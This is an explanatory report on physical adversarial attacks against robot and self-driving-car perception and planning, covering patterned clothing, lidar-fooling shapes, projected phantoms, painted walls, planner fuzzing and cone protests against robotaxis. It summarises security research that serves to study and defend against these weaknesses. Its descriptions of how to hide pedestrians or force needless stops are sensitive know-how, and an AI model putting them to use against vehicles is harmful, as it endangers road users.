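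Huang and colleagues tested their pattern on four trackers, and it raised failure rates most in those that relied most on a person detector. ByteTrack and DeepSORT link the boxes that a detector supplies. Compared with ordinary clothing, the pattern raised ByteTrack's failure rate from 8% to 89% and DeepSORT's from 8% to 57%. At worst, DeepSORT lost the wearer for 74 frames. QDTrack, which also compares people's appearance over time, went from 15% to 29%. SiamRPN++ searches each frame for a stored image of its target and doesn't use a person detector, and its failure rate rose only from 4.6% to 6.2%. A robot could not rely on this kind of tracker alone, because something else has to pick out the person first.

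The team also tested Sparse4D-v3, a 3D detector that combines information over time, on street scenes recorded from a car. It missed 36% of people without a pattern and 66% with the team's pattern. The team attributes the increase to the pattern's consistency from frame to frame, which fits with two recent rival patterns having made no difference. But the T-shirt pattern from 2020, which was not trained for this consistency, reached almost the same rate, 65%. Consistency may help, but something else about these patterns must matter too.

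### Two pedestrians and an absent stop sign

*Dynamic Deception* also addresses persistence, but by trying to keep a false detection going. The researchers, some of whom also worked on the taxonomy of system-level attacks, wanted pedestrians' clothing to make a self-driving car stop for a sign that was not there. They ran all their experiments in CARLA, a driving simulator.

The researchers needed a driving program that stopped for real stop signs, and of the 27 they tried, only SimLingo did so properly. SimLingo uses a language model to interpret the camera image as text and turns that text into driving commands, so the researchers could read what it had detected when the car slowed.

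The researchers computed the pattern using YOLOv5 as a substitute model, with 1,517 images from five simulated towns, and tested it in a sixth. They disguised it as a flower with a colour and shape similar to a stop sign's. YOLOv5 detected a stop sign in 32.6% of images with the finished pattern, compared with 0.7% with the plain flower picture.

The patch stopped the simulated car when the researchers put it on a signpost. It was too small on a pedestrian's T-shirt and worked only after they enlarged the pedestrian to an unrealistic size. So they split the pattern between two people, positioned so that the halves looked joined from the car's camera. They removed the real stop sign from a junction and had the pedestrians either stand on the pavement or walk along it at the car's speed, always stopping before the road. They tested each arrangement ten times and counted a run as a success only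 if the car stopped completely while SimLingo was reporting a stop sign.

| Clothing | Standing still | Moving with the car |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, full pattern | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Two pedestrians, half the pattern each | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Two pedestrians, only one wearing a half | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 (left), 2 of 10 (right) |
| Two pedestrians, plain flower picture | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
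| Two pedestrians, ordinary shirts | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

With one standing pedestrian, the patterned shirt had some success at the model level but failed at the system level. SimLingo reported stop signs about five times as often as pedestrians, compared with about twice as often for an ordinary shirt, but the car didn't stop. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that pedestrians who move with the car keep the pattern in view for longer, so SimLingo slows down repeatedly on the way to the junction and needs less to make it stop.

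Ten runs are enough to support part of that account. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a difference as large as five stops against none would arise by chance about 3% of the time. This figure applies when comparing two moving pedestrians with one, and when comparing moving pairs with standing pairs.

The evidence for the computed pattern is weaker. A difference as large as that between five stops with the pattern and three with the plain flower would arise by chance about 65% of the time. Even for the larger difference, between five stops with the pattern and one with ordinary shirts, the figure is about 14%. The paper applies the test only to the model's reports of stop signs and pedestrians, where the counts are much larger. Those reports don't favour the pattern either, since with two moving pedestrians SimLingo reported stop signs about 14 times as often as pedestrians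 for the computed pattern and about 26 times as often for the plain flower.

SimLingo also reported a stop sign at this junction about six times per run when there was no sign and there were no pedestrians. The experiment therefore shows that two people walking beside a cautious simulated car can sometimes make it stop, and that clothing resembling a sign may make this more likely. It is unclear whether the optimisation added anything. The researchers note that someone wearing a similar picture could stop a car without meaning to.

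Two earlier experiments that they summarise relied more on the position of the patch. In one, a simulation, a pattern on a pedestrian's clothes made a car accelerate until it hit them. The pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car, so the pattern filled far more of the image than it would have from the pavement. The other proposed mounting patches on a drone that flies alongside a second drone, which is tracking a person. The second drone then leaves its path and follows the patch instead of the person.

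### The dispute over real roads

Researchers who build patches tend to regard them as an immediate danger. *Dynamic Deception* calls its method particularly dangerous for real cars on the basis of a simulation, and Huang and colleagues describe a significant security risk to surveillance systems. The strongest evidence for doubting such claims comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested four commercial cars and found that 28 of 30 attack combinations failed.

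The researchers chose three published methods for hiding signs. In physical tests, attacks made with each method against one model had also worked against others. None of the original code was public, so the researchers rebuilt the methods and checked that their versions performed about as well as originally reported, or better. They then drove each car towards altered stop signs and speed-limit signs on an empty rooftop car park and watched whether the car displayed the sign to its driver. The cars displayed every unaltered sign correctly.

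Both successful attacks involved stop signs and the same car, and each worked in all three runs. The original papers had reported transfer rates of 19% and 46% for these methods, so this car was easier to fool than the academic models. The third method had the highest published rate, 90%, and its inventors had demonstrated it on a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test. The team reported the weakness to the manufacturer of the vulnerable car.

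Wang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the cars' memory for signs. To test this memory, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still retained the sign. They also recalculated the success rates of earlier attacks as if every car had such a memory. The rates for some methods fell from between about 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

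But memory can't explain all of the results from the cars. All six attacks failed on the one car that did not retain the sign, and poor transfer from the substitute is a more likely explanation for that. The car on which two attacks succeeded did have a memory. Memory is still an obstacle, but the road tests don't show how many of the 28 failures it caused.

The tests also have limits that could make the attacks look weaker or stronger than they are. The cars drove at 5 miles per hour, which gave them many more chances to detect each sign than at normal speed and made hiding it harder. The afternoons were sunny, which probably helped the prints show up clearly. For any one combination, three failures in three runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an attack that works up to 63% of the time, although 84 failures in a row across the 28 combinations make a generally effective attack very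 unlikely. Even if a sign's symbol is missing from the dashboard, that does not show that the car would drive through the junction.

Evidence for the other side includes the misread speed-limit signs in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, from five years earlier. Remembering signs does little to protect a car from misreading them, because the car can store the wrong speed as easily as the right one. Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide signs on their four cars, so their low success rate is weak evidence about misreading or about planted signs, where their analysis predicts attackers would do better.

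No comparable test of clothing on commercial robots appears to exist. Robots with lidar would still detect a person in a patterned shirt as a solid object and would have a reason to stop or steer around them. Camera-only robots would rely more on the detector that the shirt was meant to fool. The people most at risk might be those who wear such clothes to avoid being tracked by surveillance cameras and then cross the road in front of a machine that uses a similar detector.

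## Shapes, projections and scenery that deceive depth and distance sensing

Lidar picks up very little of a printed pattern, so someone trying to mislead its software has to change the shape, material or position of a solid object. Cameras record flat images, and software must estimate distance from them, so a projection or a painting can pass for a solid scene.

### From laser echoes to labelled boxes

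A lidar sends out pulses at fixed angles. On self-driving cars, each pulse usually yields at most one point, according to *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, so the point cloud has large gaps. Much of the research uses a 64-beam sensor, whose beams are about 0.4 degrees apart vertically, according to *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Neighbouring beams are therefore about 7 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 21 centimetres apart at 30 metres. A traffic cone one metre tall is hit by about 14 beams at 10 metres but only about 5 at 30 metres. Because so few points represent the cone, changing its surface can alter a good share of them.

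Kim and Kaur (2024) explain in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that lidar treats a missing echo as an absence of objects, even though the pulse may have passed through something transparent or hit a surface that absorbed it. Reflective surfaces can also produce false readings.

The simplest software groups points that lie close together and reports each cluster as an obstacle, without identifying it. Many learned detectors divide the space around the car into small cells or upright columns, summarise the points in each, and pass the resulting grid to a neural network. Others process the points directly. Either way, the network proposes and scores boxes much as a camera detector does.

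An object that researchers call invisible to a lidar detector is usually still visible to the lidar itself. When the software drops a low-scoring bounding box, the object's points stay in the point cloud. Whether the robot hits the object depends on whether another part of the software uses those points, as Autoware's raw obstacles and occupancy grid can.

### Strange shapes and strange cargo

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) adapted the method behind printed patches to solid objects, using a program that adjusts a shape's surface instead of pixel colours. The researchers 3D-printed one of their shapes, recorded it with a lidar on a moving car, and ran the recording through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The detector missed the object in all 36 frames, but found an ordinary box in 12 of 18. Another of their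 shapes was classified as a pedestrian, so geometry can change an object's apparent class as well as hide it. The test used only lidar, and a camera could still have detected either object.

An object can also hide something next to it. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu, Ren and colleagues designed a shape to make a detector miss the car carrying it on its roof. They took street recordings from the public KITTI collection, calculated where the laser beams would have struck the object, and added those points. The attack hid the car from one version of the detector PIXOR in 80.9% of cases, from PointPillars in 57.5% and from PointRCNN in 32.3%. PointRCNN can propose a box from every point, and Tu and colleagues suggest that a nearby car returns too many points for the attack to suppress every proposal.

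Their definition of "hidden" was broad. A detection counted only if the area shared by the reported box and the true one was more than 0.7 of their combined area. A box of the right size but a fifth of a car's length too far forward would score 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. The car would then count as hidden, even though a planner that received that box would probably still brake.

Ordinary cargo had some of the same effect. An unmodified couch on the roof hid the car from PIXOR in 23.3% of cases, and an unmodified canoe did so in 26.9%. Small changes to their surfaces raised those rates to 68.6% and 59.5%. When Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs, the success rate of their best attack fell from 77.3% to 14.4%, and PIXOR's ordinary accuracy did not drop. Much of the weakness therefore came from how rarely loaded roofs appeared in the training data.

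Cheng and colleagues repeated the rooftop attack on five detectors published between 2018 and 2021, and added a plain sphere as a control. The optimised shapes look less impressive next to the sphere, which lowered PointPillars' average precision by 26%, compared with 36% for the earlier team's shape and 44% for the new one. Against PV-RCNN, the sphere did more damage than the earlier team's shape, 21.5% compared with 7%. These are relative drops in precision, so they can't be compared with the 80% from 2020. Cheng and colleagues also printed an object and tried it on a small car in front of a real lidar, but only as a demonstration.

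An object's position can matter more than its shape in deceiving lidar. In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2021), the researchers searched for places where extra lidar points would disrupt a detector, then put reflective objects there without designing their shape. They carried out the attack physically with commercial drones. The attack targeted the lidar perception model, so cameras may still provide a check.

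### Newer detectors and people with their hands full

In the most thorough recent test, *OBJVanish* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) put pedestrians into the CARLA simulator and altered one feature at a time. It changed the structure of the body or how brightly it reflected the laser, or gave the figure things to carry, such as boxes and umbrellas. The table shows how often six detectors found the figures, averaged over three simulated scenes.

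| Detector | Unaltered figure | Altered body structure | Altered reflection | Carrying objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN (2019) | 90.7% | 50.4% | 73.0% | 34.9% |
| IA-SSD (2022) | 83.8% | 21.8% | 66.2% | 31.0% |
| PDV (2022) | 80.4% | 80.1% | 64.2% | 14.1% |
| VoxelNeXt (2023) | 84.6% | 84.5% | 68.8% | 21.5% |
| HEDNet (2023) | 86.9% | 84.1% | 72.5% | 22.2% |
| SAFDNet (2024) | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 30.0% |

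The three newest detectors handled changes to the body's structure well but performed about as badly as the oldest when people carried objects. In the European street study, by contrast, camera detectors more easily detected people with bent elbows, who often carry something.

Li and colleagues then automated the search. Their program describes a figure in words, with a verb, an object and a position on the body, and a generative model turns the description into a 3D shape. The program calculates the lidar points the shape would return and adjusts the description to lower the detector's confidence. Attacks tuned on PointRCNN succeeded in 87.7% of cases on average across the six detectors. Random descriptions from the same vocabulary succeeded in 71.0%, so most of the effect required no optimisation and could occur by accident, for example when someone is moving house.

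For the physical test, the team limited the program to combinations of 13 real objects and fine-tuned the detectors on about 5,000 frames of real lidar data. Participants then walked in front of a parked car with a 128-beam lidar on a test field. The detectors missed people with the chosen objects in 82% to 91% of cases when they approached and 72% to 83% when they crossed sideways. The results table gives no miss rate for the same people walking empty-handed, so it doesn't show how much the objects contributed. The test covered only lidar detection, with no camera, tracker or brakes, and none of the detectors was a commercial product.

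Two studies from 2026 test newer detector designs but not placed objects. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) altered recorded points digitally and found that some high-capacity detectors were especially fragile when points shifted position. Its black-box attack typically lowered performance by less than 2.6%. *ATLAS* (2026) uses simulated laser interference to test detectors that combine several frames or add camera images. It is still unclear, then, how well a detector that uses earlier frames would handle a person carrying an awkward load. Earlier frames may help less than they do against printed patterns, because an object keeps its shape from one frame to the next. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) cites earlier findings that such errors persist over time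 and appear plausible to later stages of the software.

### One object against camera and lidar

Combining a camera with lidar should defeat most of these attacks, as long as at least one of them gives a correct result. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for a single object that would fool both. Changing an object's shape alters both its lidar points and its shading and outline in the camera image. Their program simulated both effects at every step and adjusted the surface until neither model detected the object.

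The researchers tested optimised versions of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car in 100 recorded street scenes, using camera and lidar models from Apollo and Autoware.AI, an earlier version of Autoware. An attack counted as successful only if both models missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it. The cone and the bench succeeded in every scene and the toy car in 91% to 97%. A cone with random dents of similar size succeeded in only 8%, so the attack depended almost entirely on optimisation, unlike those in the rooftop and pedestrian studies. Objects designed for one pair of models fooled other pairs about 75% of the time.

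The traffic cone collision described in the taxonomy of system-level attacks comes from this study's simulator tests. A car controlled by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 kilometres per hour and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. Camera and lidar missed the altered cone in every frame, so the tracker had no earlier detection to use.

In the first of two physical tests, a car-mounted lidar recorded a full-size printed cube on a real road. Apollo's detector found the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary cube. The team then lost access to the car, so they built a miniature road in the laboratory and placed a small printed cone at 20 positions in front of a phone camera and a lidar. Both models missed it at 18 positions, while the system detected an ordinary cone at 19. The team did not drive a complete vehicle at either object.

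Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the models. They tested systems that combine finished detections by fixed rules, not networks that merge camera and lidar data internally. They also left out radar, which might have detected the object, although they note that changing an object's shape can affect radar too.

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that two small objects continuously hid another vehicle from a combined camera and lidar perception system on a real-world research vehicle testbed. This makes it hard to treat the 2021 result as an artefact of simulation, but it doesn't show that the attack would work on a commercial robotaxi with many overlapping sensors and software that the attacker has never seen.

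### How a camera estimates distance

A person 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres and a 17-centimetre doll at 2 metres take up the same height in a photograph. If software knows the real height *H* of an object, it can calculate the distance *Z* from the object's height *h* in the image:

*Z* = *f* × *H* / *h*

Here *f* is the focal length of the camera in pixels. With an *f* of 1,000, a 1.7-metre person who is 85 pixels tall in the image is 20 metres away. Depth networks learn to use apparent size, along with cues such as where an object meets the ground and how parallel lines converge. These cues are reliable only when the scene is an ordinary one.

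Two cameras side by side measure distance more directly. The same point appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and its distance is *Z* = *f* × *B* / *s*, where *B* is the gap between the cameras and *s* is the shift in pixels. A single moving camera can use a similar method, because nearby things grow faster in the image than distant ones as the camera approaches.

### Projected phantoms

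A projector can put a human figure on a road at night with the right outline and proportions. The figure has no depth, but a detector that looks for a person's outline in single frames may not use depth. Nassi and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, called such images phantoms and tested them on two commercial products, the Mobileye 630 driver-assistance unit and Tesla's Autopilot. A Tesla treated a projected figure as a pedestrian and slowed down. The researchers also hid a road sign in a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second. Autopilot stopped the car in the road, and the Mobileye unit issued a false notification.

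Phantoms fool cameras but not lidar or radar. The Tesla in these tests slowed down for a projected person even though it had radar, which would not have detected the projection. Nassi and colleagues attribute this to a policy of erring on the side of caution, since braking seems safer when only one sensor detects a pedestrian. Adding a sensor therefore protects a robot from phantoms only if the software can reject camera detections that the added sensor doesn't confirm. A robot running such software may hit a real person whom the added sensor has missed.

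A phantom, like a planted sign, has to mislead the detector only briefly, whereas a rooftop object or an altered cone has to do so for most of the car's approach. These tests are six years old, and both companies have since changed their products, so the results don't show how a current car would respond.

### The painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTube presenter and engineer Mark Rober published the video *Can You Fool a Self-Driving Car?* On a closed course, he drove a Tesla Model Y with Autopilot towards a foam wall painted to look like a continuation of the road. The Tesla drove through the wall, while a Lexus with a Luminar lidar system stopped.

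A landscape painted on a wall appears to have depth in a single camera image, because its lines converge and its trees shrink towards the horizon as they would in a real scene. The difference becomes visible when the car moves. Suppose the wall is 20 metres ahead and shows a tree that looks 100 metres away. After the car has driven 5 metres, the painted tree is 33% larger in the image (20/15 of its former size), whereas a real tree 100 metres away would be only 5% larger. Two cameras side by side would also measure the same distance to the painted sky, tree and road. The video from a camera-only car therefore contains enough information to reveal the wall, if the network has learned to use it. Lidar doesn't need this inference, because its points fall on a flat surface straight ahead.

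Critics of the test pointed out that Rober used Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, and that Luminar had an interest in a good result for lidar. Viewers also noticed that Autopilot appeared to switch off just before the impact, but this does little to excuse the car's failure to stop. At 40 miles per hour, roughly the speed in the video, a car needs more than 20 metres and about two and a half seconds to stop, so when Autopilot switched off it was already too late to brake to a stop.

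The choice of software matters more. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. An older Model Y did not react to his wall and he had to brake, but a Cybertruck with a newer computer and software stopped. If both results are sound, a camera-only car can detect a painted wall, so Rober's result applies to one driver-assistance system, not to cameras in general. But neither man ran enough trials to give a failure rate, and their tests used different walls, vehicles and lighting. Rober also changed the sensor and the software together, so his comparison can't show how much of the difference came from lidar.

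### Indoor robots that take a wrong turn

A robot may find its way through an unfamiliar building using a navigation agent, a program that chooses each move from camera views and a goal such as "go to the kitchen". *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) reviews attacks that alter objects along the route. In early work from 2020, Liu and colleagues changed the textures and 3D shapes of objects in the views that mattered most to the agent. In 2024, Yang and colleagues optimised an object's appearance so that an agent trained to follow spoken or written directions would behave as the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues, also in 2024, attached patches to objects and adjusted the patches' texture and transparency over many viewpoints, since a robot sees an object from several sides as it passes.

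All three teams showed their attacks in simulated buildings, and the survey classes the two from 2024 as white-box. The attacks target what the robot concludes from its camera. A lidar or bump sensor could still keep the robot from hitting furniture, but it would not reveal that the robot was heading for the wrong room. Ma and colleagues argue that altered surroundings can remain effective across models, tasks and software updates. That may be true of simple obstructions, but the clothing experiments suggest it is not true of computed textures, since patterns that fooled one version of a detector often failed on the next.

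Many indoor robots and drones also build a map from camera images. The software picks out distinctive points, such as the corners of a picture frame, and works out the robot's movement from how they shift between frames. Small errors accumulate, so when the robot recognises a place it has already visited, the software adjusts the map so that the two visits coincide. This correction, called loop closure, depends on different places looking different.

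Identical posters in two corridors can cause mapping software to treat the second corridor as a return to the first and merge them, which distorts the map around them. Ikram and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Aliasing++*, deliberately caused this error, called a false loop closure, with copies of a highly textured patch. Matching doors and repeated wallpaper can cause it accidentally. Mapping software also relies on most landmarks staying still, so when a large patterned object fills the view as it moves past, the robot may mistake the object's motion for its own.

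These patterns corrupt the camera's map but don't affect lidar or the sensors that count wheel turns. A wheeled robot can therefore detect the error if the map shows that it moved ten metres while its wheels turned only once. A small drone has no wheels to check against and often no lidar. Public tests of such patterns on commercial household robots are hard to find.

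## Ordinary objects that make a robot stop

A robot can get stuck even when its sensors and map are correct. Its planner decides whether to go, wait or steer around the objects detected, using safety margins and traffic rules that engineers chose in advance. An ordinary object in an awkward place can therefore make the planner treat a clear road as blocked. Security researchers long neglected this weakness.

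### How a clear lane becomes a blocked one

Before a self-driving car continues along a lane, its planner checks that the car will fit. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows a simplified version of this check from Apollo. The planner starts with the two edges of the lane, then considers each stationary object nearby. It adds a safety margin to the side of the object that faces the car, and if the margin reaches into the lane, it reduces the usable space. If the remaining space is narrower than the car, the planner marks the lane as blocked.

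When objects stand just outside the lane on both sides, the planner therefore stops the car if

*L* − 2*m* < *W*

where *L* is the width of the lane, *m* is the safety margin and *W* is the width of the car. To take made-up round numbers, a 2-metre car in a 3-metre lane has half a metre to spare on each side, and a human driver would slow down and carry on. With a margin of 60 centimetres, the planner finds only 1.8 metres of usable space and stops. On a single-lane road it has no other lane to use, so it stays there.

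The margin allows for slight errors in measured positions and in how the car follows its path. In Apollo, it caused trouble because it stayed the same wherever the obstacle stood.

Following traffic rules can also leave a car stuck. At an American four-way stop, vehicles leave in the order they arrived, so Apollo's planner lists the vehicles and bicycles that got there first and waits for them to go. If one of them never moves, the car keeps waiting. A planner that never crosses a solid line also can't get past a broken-down van, although most human drivers would check for traffic and go around it.

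### Searching the code for needless stops

Wan and colleagues built a program called PlanFuzz to find such flaws automatically. It is a fuzzer, a tool that runs software on large numbers of altered inputs until something goes wrong. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes and frozen programs. A planner that stops the car for no good reason is still running normally, so the researchers first had to define a needless stop. They used a rule that they call a planning invariant, which for driving along a lane has this form:

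(C(*x*) for every object *x* in *O*) → not Stop

*O* is the set of objects around the car, and C(*x*) is a condition that depends on the type of object. A stationary object must be entirely off the road. A pedestrian must be off the road and show no intention of entering it. Another vehicle must be following the car or keeping to a lane the car doesn't need. If every object meets its condition and the planner still stops, PlanFuzz has found a flaw. Stopping for a box in the middle of the lane doesn't count, because the box isn't off the road.

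PlanFuzz takes a moment from a simulated drive, adds random objects, and moves any object that breaks a condition to the nearest permitted position. It then runs the planner and measures how close the code came to a decision to stop. In the lane check, part of that measure is how much wider the usable space was than the car, so an arrangement that left 10 centimetres to spare scores better than one that left 50. PlanFuzz keeps the best arrangements, alters and recombines their objects, and tries again. Recording only whether the car stopped would give the search almost no guidance, because the car almost never stops.

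The researchers tested two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware on 40 simulated drives covering eight kinds of situation. They gave the planners the true position and size of every object, so perception errors could not have caused the results. PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware.

| Situation | What triggers the flaw | What the planner does | Software |
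|---|---|---|---|
| Driving along a lane | Stationary objects beside the lane | Stops permanently | Apollo and Autoware (one flaw each) |
| Driving along a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Makes an emergency stop | Autoware |
| Changing lane | A vehicle following behind | Gives up the lane change | Apollo |
| Passing a stopped vehicle | Something in front of that vehicle | Stops permanently | Apollo |
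| Passing a stopped vehicle | A stationary object off the road | Stops permanently | Apollo |
| Traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Stops permanently | Apollo |
| Traffic lights | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Makes an emergency stop, perhaps a permanent one | Apollo |
| Stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Stops permanently | Apollo |

Wan and colleagues think only one of the nine flaws, the one involving an off-road object beside a stopped vehicle, is a programming mistake. They trace the other eight to margins that were too wide or to overcautious guesses about what others would do. Those are harder to fix, because a margin small enough to prevent a needless stop on one street might cause a collision on another.

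A general-purpose fuzzer found none of the flaws in 24 hours, whereas PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average. The comparison somewhat favours PlanFuzz, because the researchers used only starting points where it had already succeeded. Versions of PlanFuzz without the closeness measure or without the conditions on objects found all nine flaws, but took about four times as long.

The researchers checked every flaw by hand and report no false alarms. Whether they are right depends on their conditions, which they derived from common driving norms. Few people would defend waiting forever for a parked bicycle. The pedestrian standing by a crossing is a harder case. Many careful drivers would stop briefly to see whether the person wanted to cross, so the planner's error is mainly that it never starts again.

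### Boxes by the road and a car driven by hand

For three of the flaws, Wan and colleagues ran the complete driving software in a simulator more than ten times. In one scene, cardboard boxes stood on both sides of a single-lane road, well clear of the lane. A car running Autoware detected them and stopped about 10 metres short. It had not moved half an hour later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it never would. In another scene, a car running Apollo reached an empty junction with a stop sign and waited indefinitely for two bicycles parked at the roadside.

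The test with a real car was more limited. The researchers marked out a lane in a car park, placed a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and drove a lidar-equipped car through manually for safety. They then ran the recording through Autoware's perception and planning software, which located both objects correctly and produced a decision to stop in every frame. This confirms that real sensor data trigger the flaw, but it doesn't show how a car under Autoware's control would behave from moment to moment, because the human driver kept going regardless of the planner's decisions.

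The findings also apply to particular software. Wan and colleagues confirmed the seven Apollo flaws in version 6.0, the latest at the time, but that code is now several years old. PlanFuzz needs the source code, which robotaxi companies don't publish. Wan and colleagues do cite a passenger's video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes near cones that weren't blocking its way. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect the planner, though they acknowledge that nobody has published the cause. Remote staff intervened twice and made things worse, and a roadside crew had to come out.

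Nobody staged that scene, and needless stops can cause crashes as well as delays. Phoenix New Times' *Angry Residents, Abrupt Stops* describes a Waymo minivan that braked without warning on a three-lane road near Phoenix in October 2020 after displaying a code like "stop recommended". A pickup travelling at the 45 mph speed limit swerved and clipped it, but nobody was injured. Someone able to cause such a stop at will could choose a road where the traffic behind was faster and closer.

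### Longer routes and hidden obstacles

A robot in a warehouse or hospital has no lanes and few traffic rules, so its planner mostly searches a map for a route. A common method, A* (pronounced "A star"), divides the map into cells and explores the most promising ones first. It ranks each cell *n* by

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g*(*n*) is the cost of reaching the cell from the start and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. With a suitable estimate, A* finds the cheapest route on the map. If an obstacle appears on that route, the robot runs the search again and takes the next best one, which may be much longer.

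In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much delay a single obstacle could cause. Their program tried an obstacle at each step of the planned route, reran A* each time, and kept the position that produced the longest detour. In a simulated warehouse with 23 destinations, the obstacle delayed the robot by 17.8 seconds on average, or 36%. In 8.7% of attempts, it appeared too late or where the robot could easily avoid it.

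In tests of a real four-legged robot on three small courses, the length of the delay depended on the layout. A tunnel caused the largest delay, averaging 10 seconds. The delay was negligible on a second course, which had a turn, and almost 10% of the journey time on a third. An attacker has much more to exploit in a building with a few long corridors than in one with many alternative routes.

Szvoren and colleagues used malicious software to add an obstacle to the robot's map, without placing a physical object. They assumed the attacker knew the map, the robot's position and its goal. The detour calculation would be the same for a real crate, but the timing would differ. Suppose a robot has a 40-metre route and a 70-metre alternative. If the obstacle is on its map at the start, it travels 70 metres. If it detects a crate only after 20 metres and has to turn back, it travels 20 + 20 + 70,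 or 110 metres. A real crate could therefore delay the robot more than a false map entry, unless someone moved the crate out of the way.

The same paper summarises earlier attacks on motion planners, which work out the robot's detailed movements. Vemprala and colleagues attacked planners that start with a rough path and improve it step by step, making them fail or take longer to compute a path. Wu and colleagues made small changes to the physical surroundings. Their planner-failure attacks prevented the planner from finding a valid path, with failure rates of up to 95%. In their blind-spot attacks, an obstacle stood where the robot's sensors could not detect it, so the planner chose a path that seemed clear and the robot hit the obstacle, with collision rates of up to 90%.

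A blind-spot attack works because the planner treats space it can't see as empty. The obvious remedy is to treat hidden space as occupied or to slow down near it, but that would let anyone slow the robot by blocking its view with a screen, even if nothing is behind it.

### A painted trap, cones and eggs

The best-known picture of a car trapped by a traffic rule is *Autonomous Trap 001*, made by the artist James Bridle in 2017. It shows a car inside a ring of road markings that drivers may legally cross to enter but not to leave. Bridle made it as a comment on machines that follow rules literally. No commercial self-driving car is known to have been caught this way, and the picture is not evidence that one would be. To be trapped, a car would have to treat the markings as genuine, give them priority over its map and have no procedure for leaving a position with no legal exit.

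In the summer of 2023, a protest group called Safe Street Rebel stopped robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars, run by Waymo and Cruise, stayed put until someone intervened. The group opposed plans to expand the service and complained that the cars were already obstructing buses and emergency vehicles. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission still allowed both companies to charge for rides at all hours.

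The companies have not published the logic behind these stops, but a cone on the bonnet probably works because it is closer to the car than any safe distance and stays there if the car reverses. The sensors correctly detect an object in front of them. A human taxi driver would get out and remove the cone, but a driverless car has to wait for help.

In Denver, a man used cones to hold Waymo robotaxis in place so that he could harass them. Waymo launched its driverless service there in September 2026, and by late November its investigators had linked him to about 30 incidents. Attack of the Fanboy, citing a police report described by *The New York Times*, reports that he stopped his own car in front of Waymo vehicles, put orange cones around them "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving", and threw eggs at them, sometimes from his car. At least one robotaxi had a passenger, who later said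 he had felt safe.

His motive is unknown. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos More Than 30* speculates that he may resent competition from driverless taxis, because his car belonged to a fleet leased to Lyft drivers. Whatever his reasons, the cones were a deliberate denial of service, but his car was also in the way, so they were probably not the only thing holding the vehicles in place.

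Waymo asked for charges in seven of the incidents. A deputy district attorney decided against charges and called it a civil matter. A spokesman for the office told *The Denver Post* that "because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed". The office later said it was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to stop the behaviour. According to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, the case was still unresolved on 3 December. Waymo says it had to take the cars out of service for cleaning. Some reports put the cost at about $2,000 so far, while Stumpf gives that figure as a maximum.

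In 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with vandalising several Waymo cars. According to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*, he allegedly dived onto one car's bonnet and put a cone on its sensors, but he was also accused of caving in a windscreen and damaging tyres and a mirror. Three of the four charges alleged more than $400 of damage. Forcing a robot to stop needlessly usually breaks nothing, so a law that measures harm by repair costs may miss most of the harm this kind of attack causes.

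### Cars that drove past the cones

While the Denver man was stopping Waymo's cars with a few cones, other cars in the same fleet were entering freeway lanes that road crews had closed with signs and rows of cones.

The problem first appeared in spring 2026. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports six incidents in Phoenix, where cars missed ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones, and seven in the San Francisco area, where cars drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo paused freeway trips in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, in a recall overseen by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The remedy was software improvements and new operating procedures, according to Quartz (2026).

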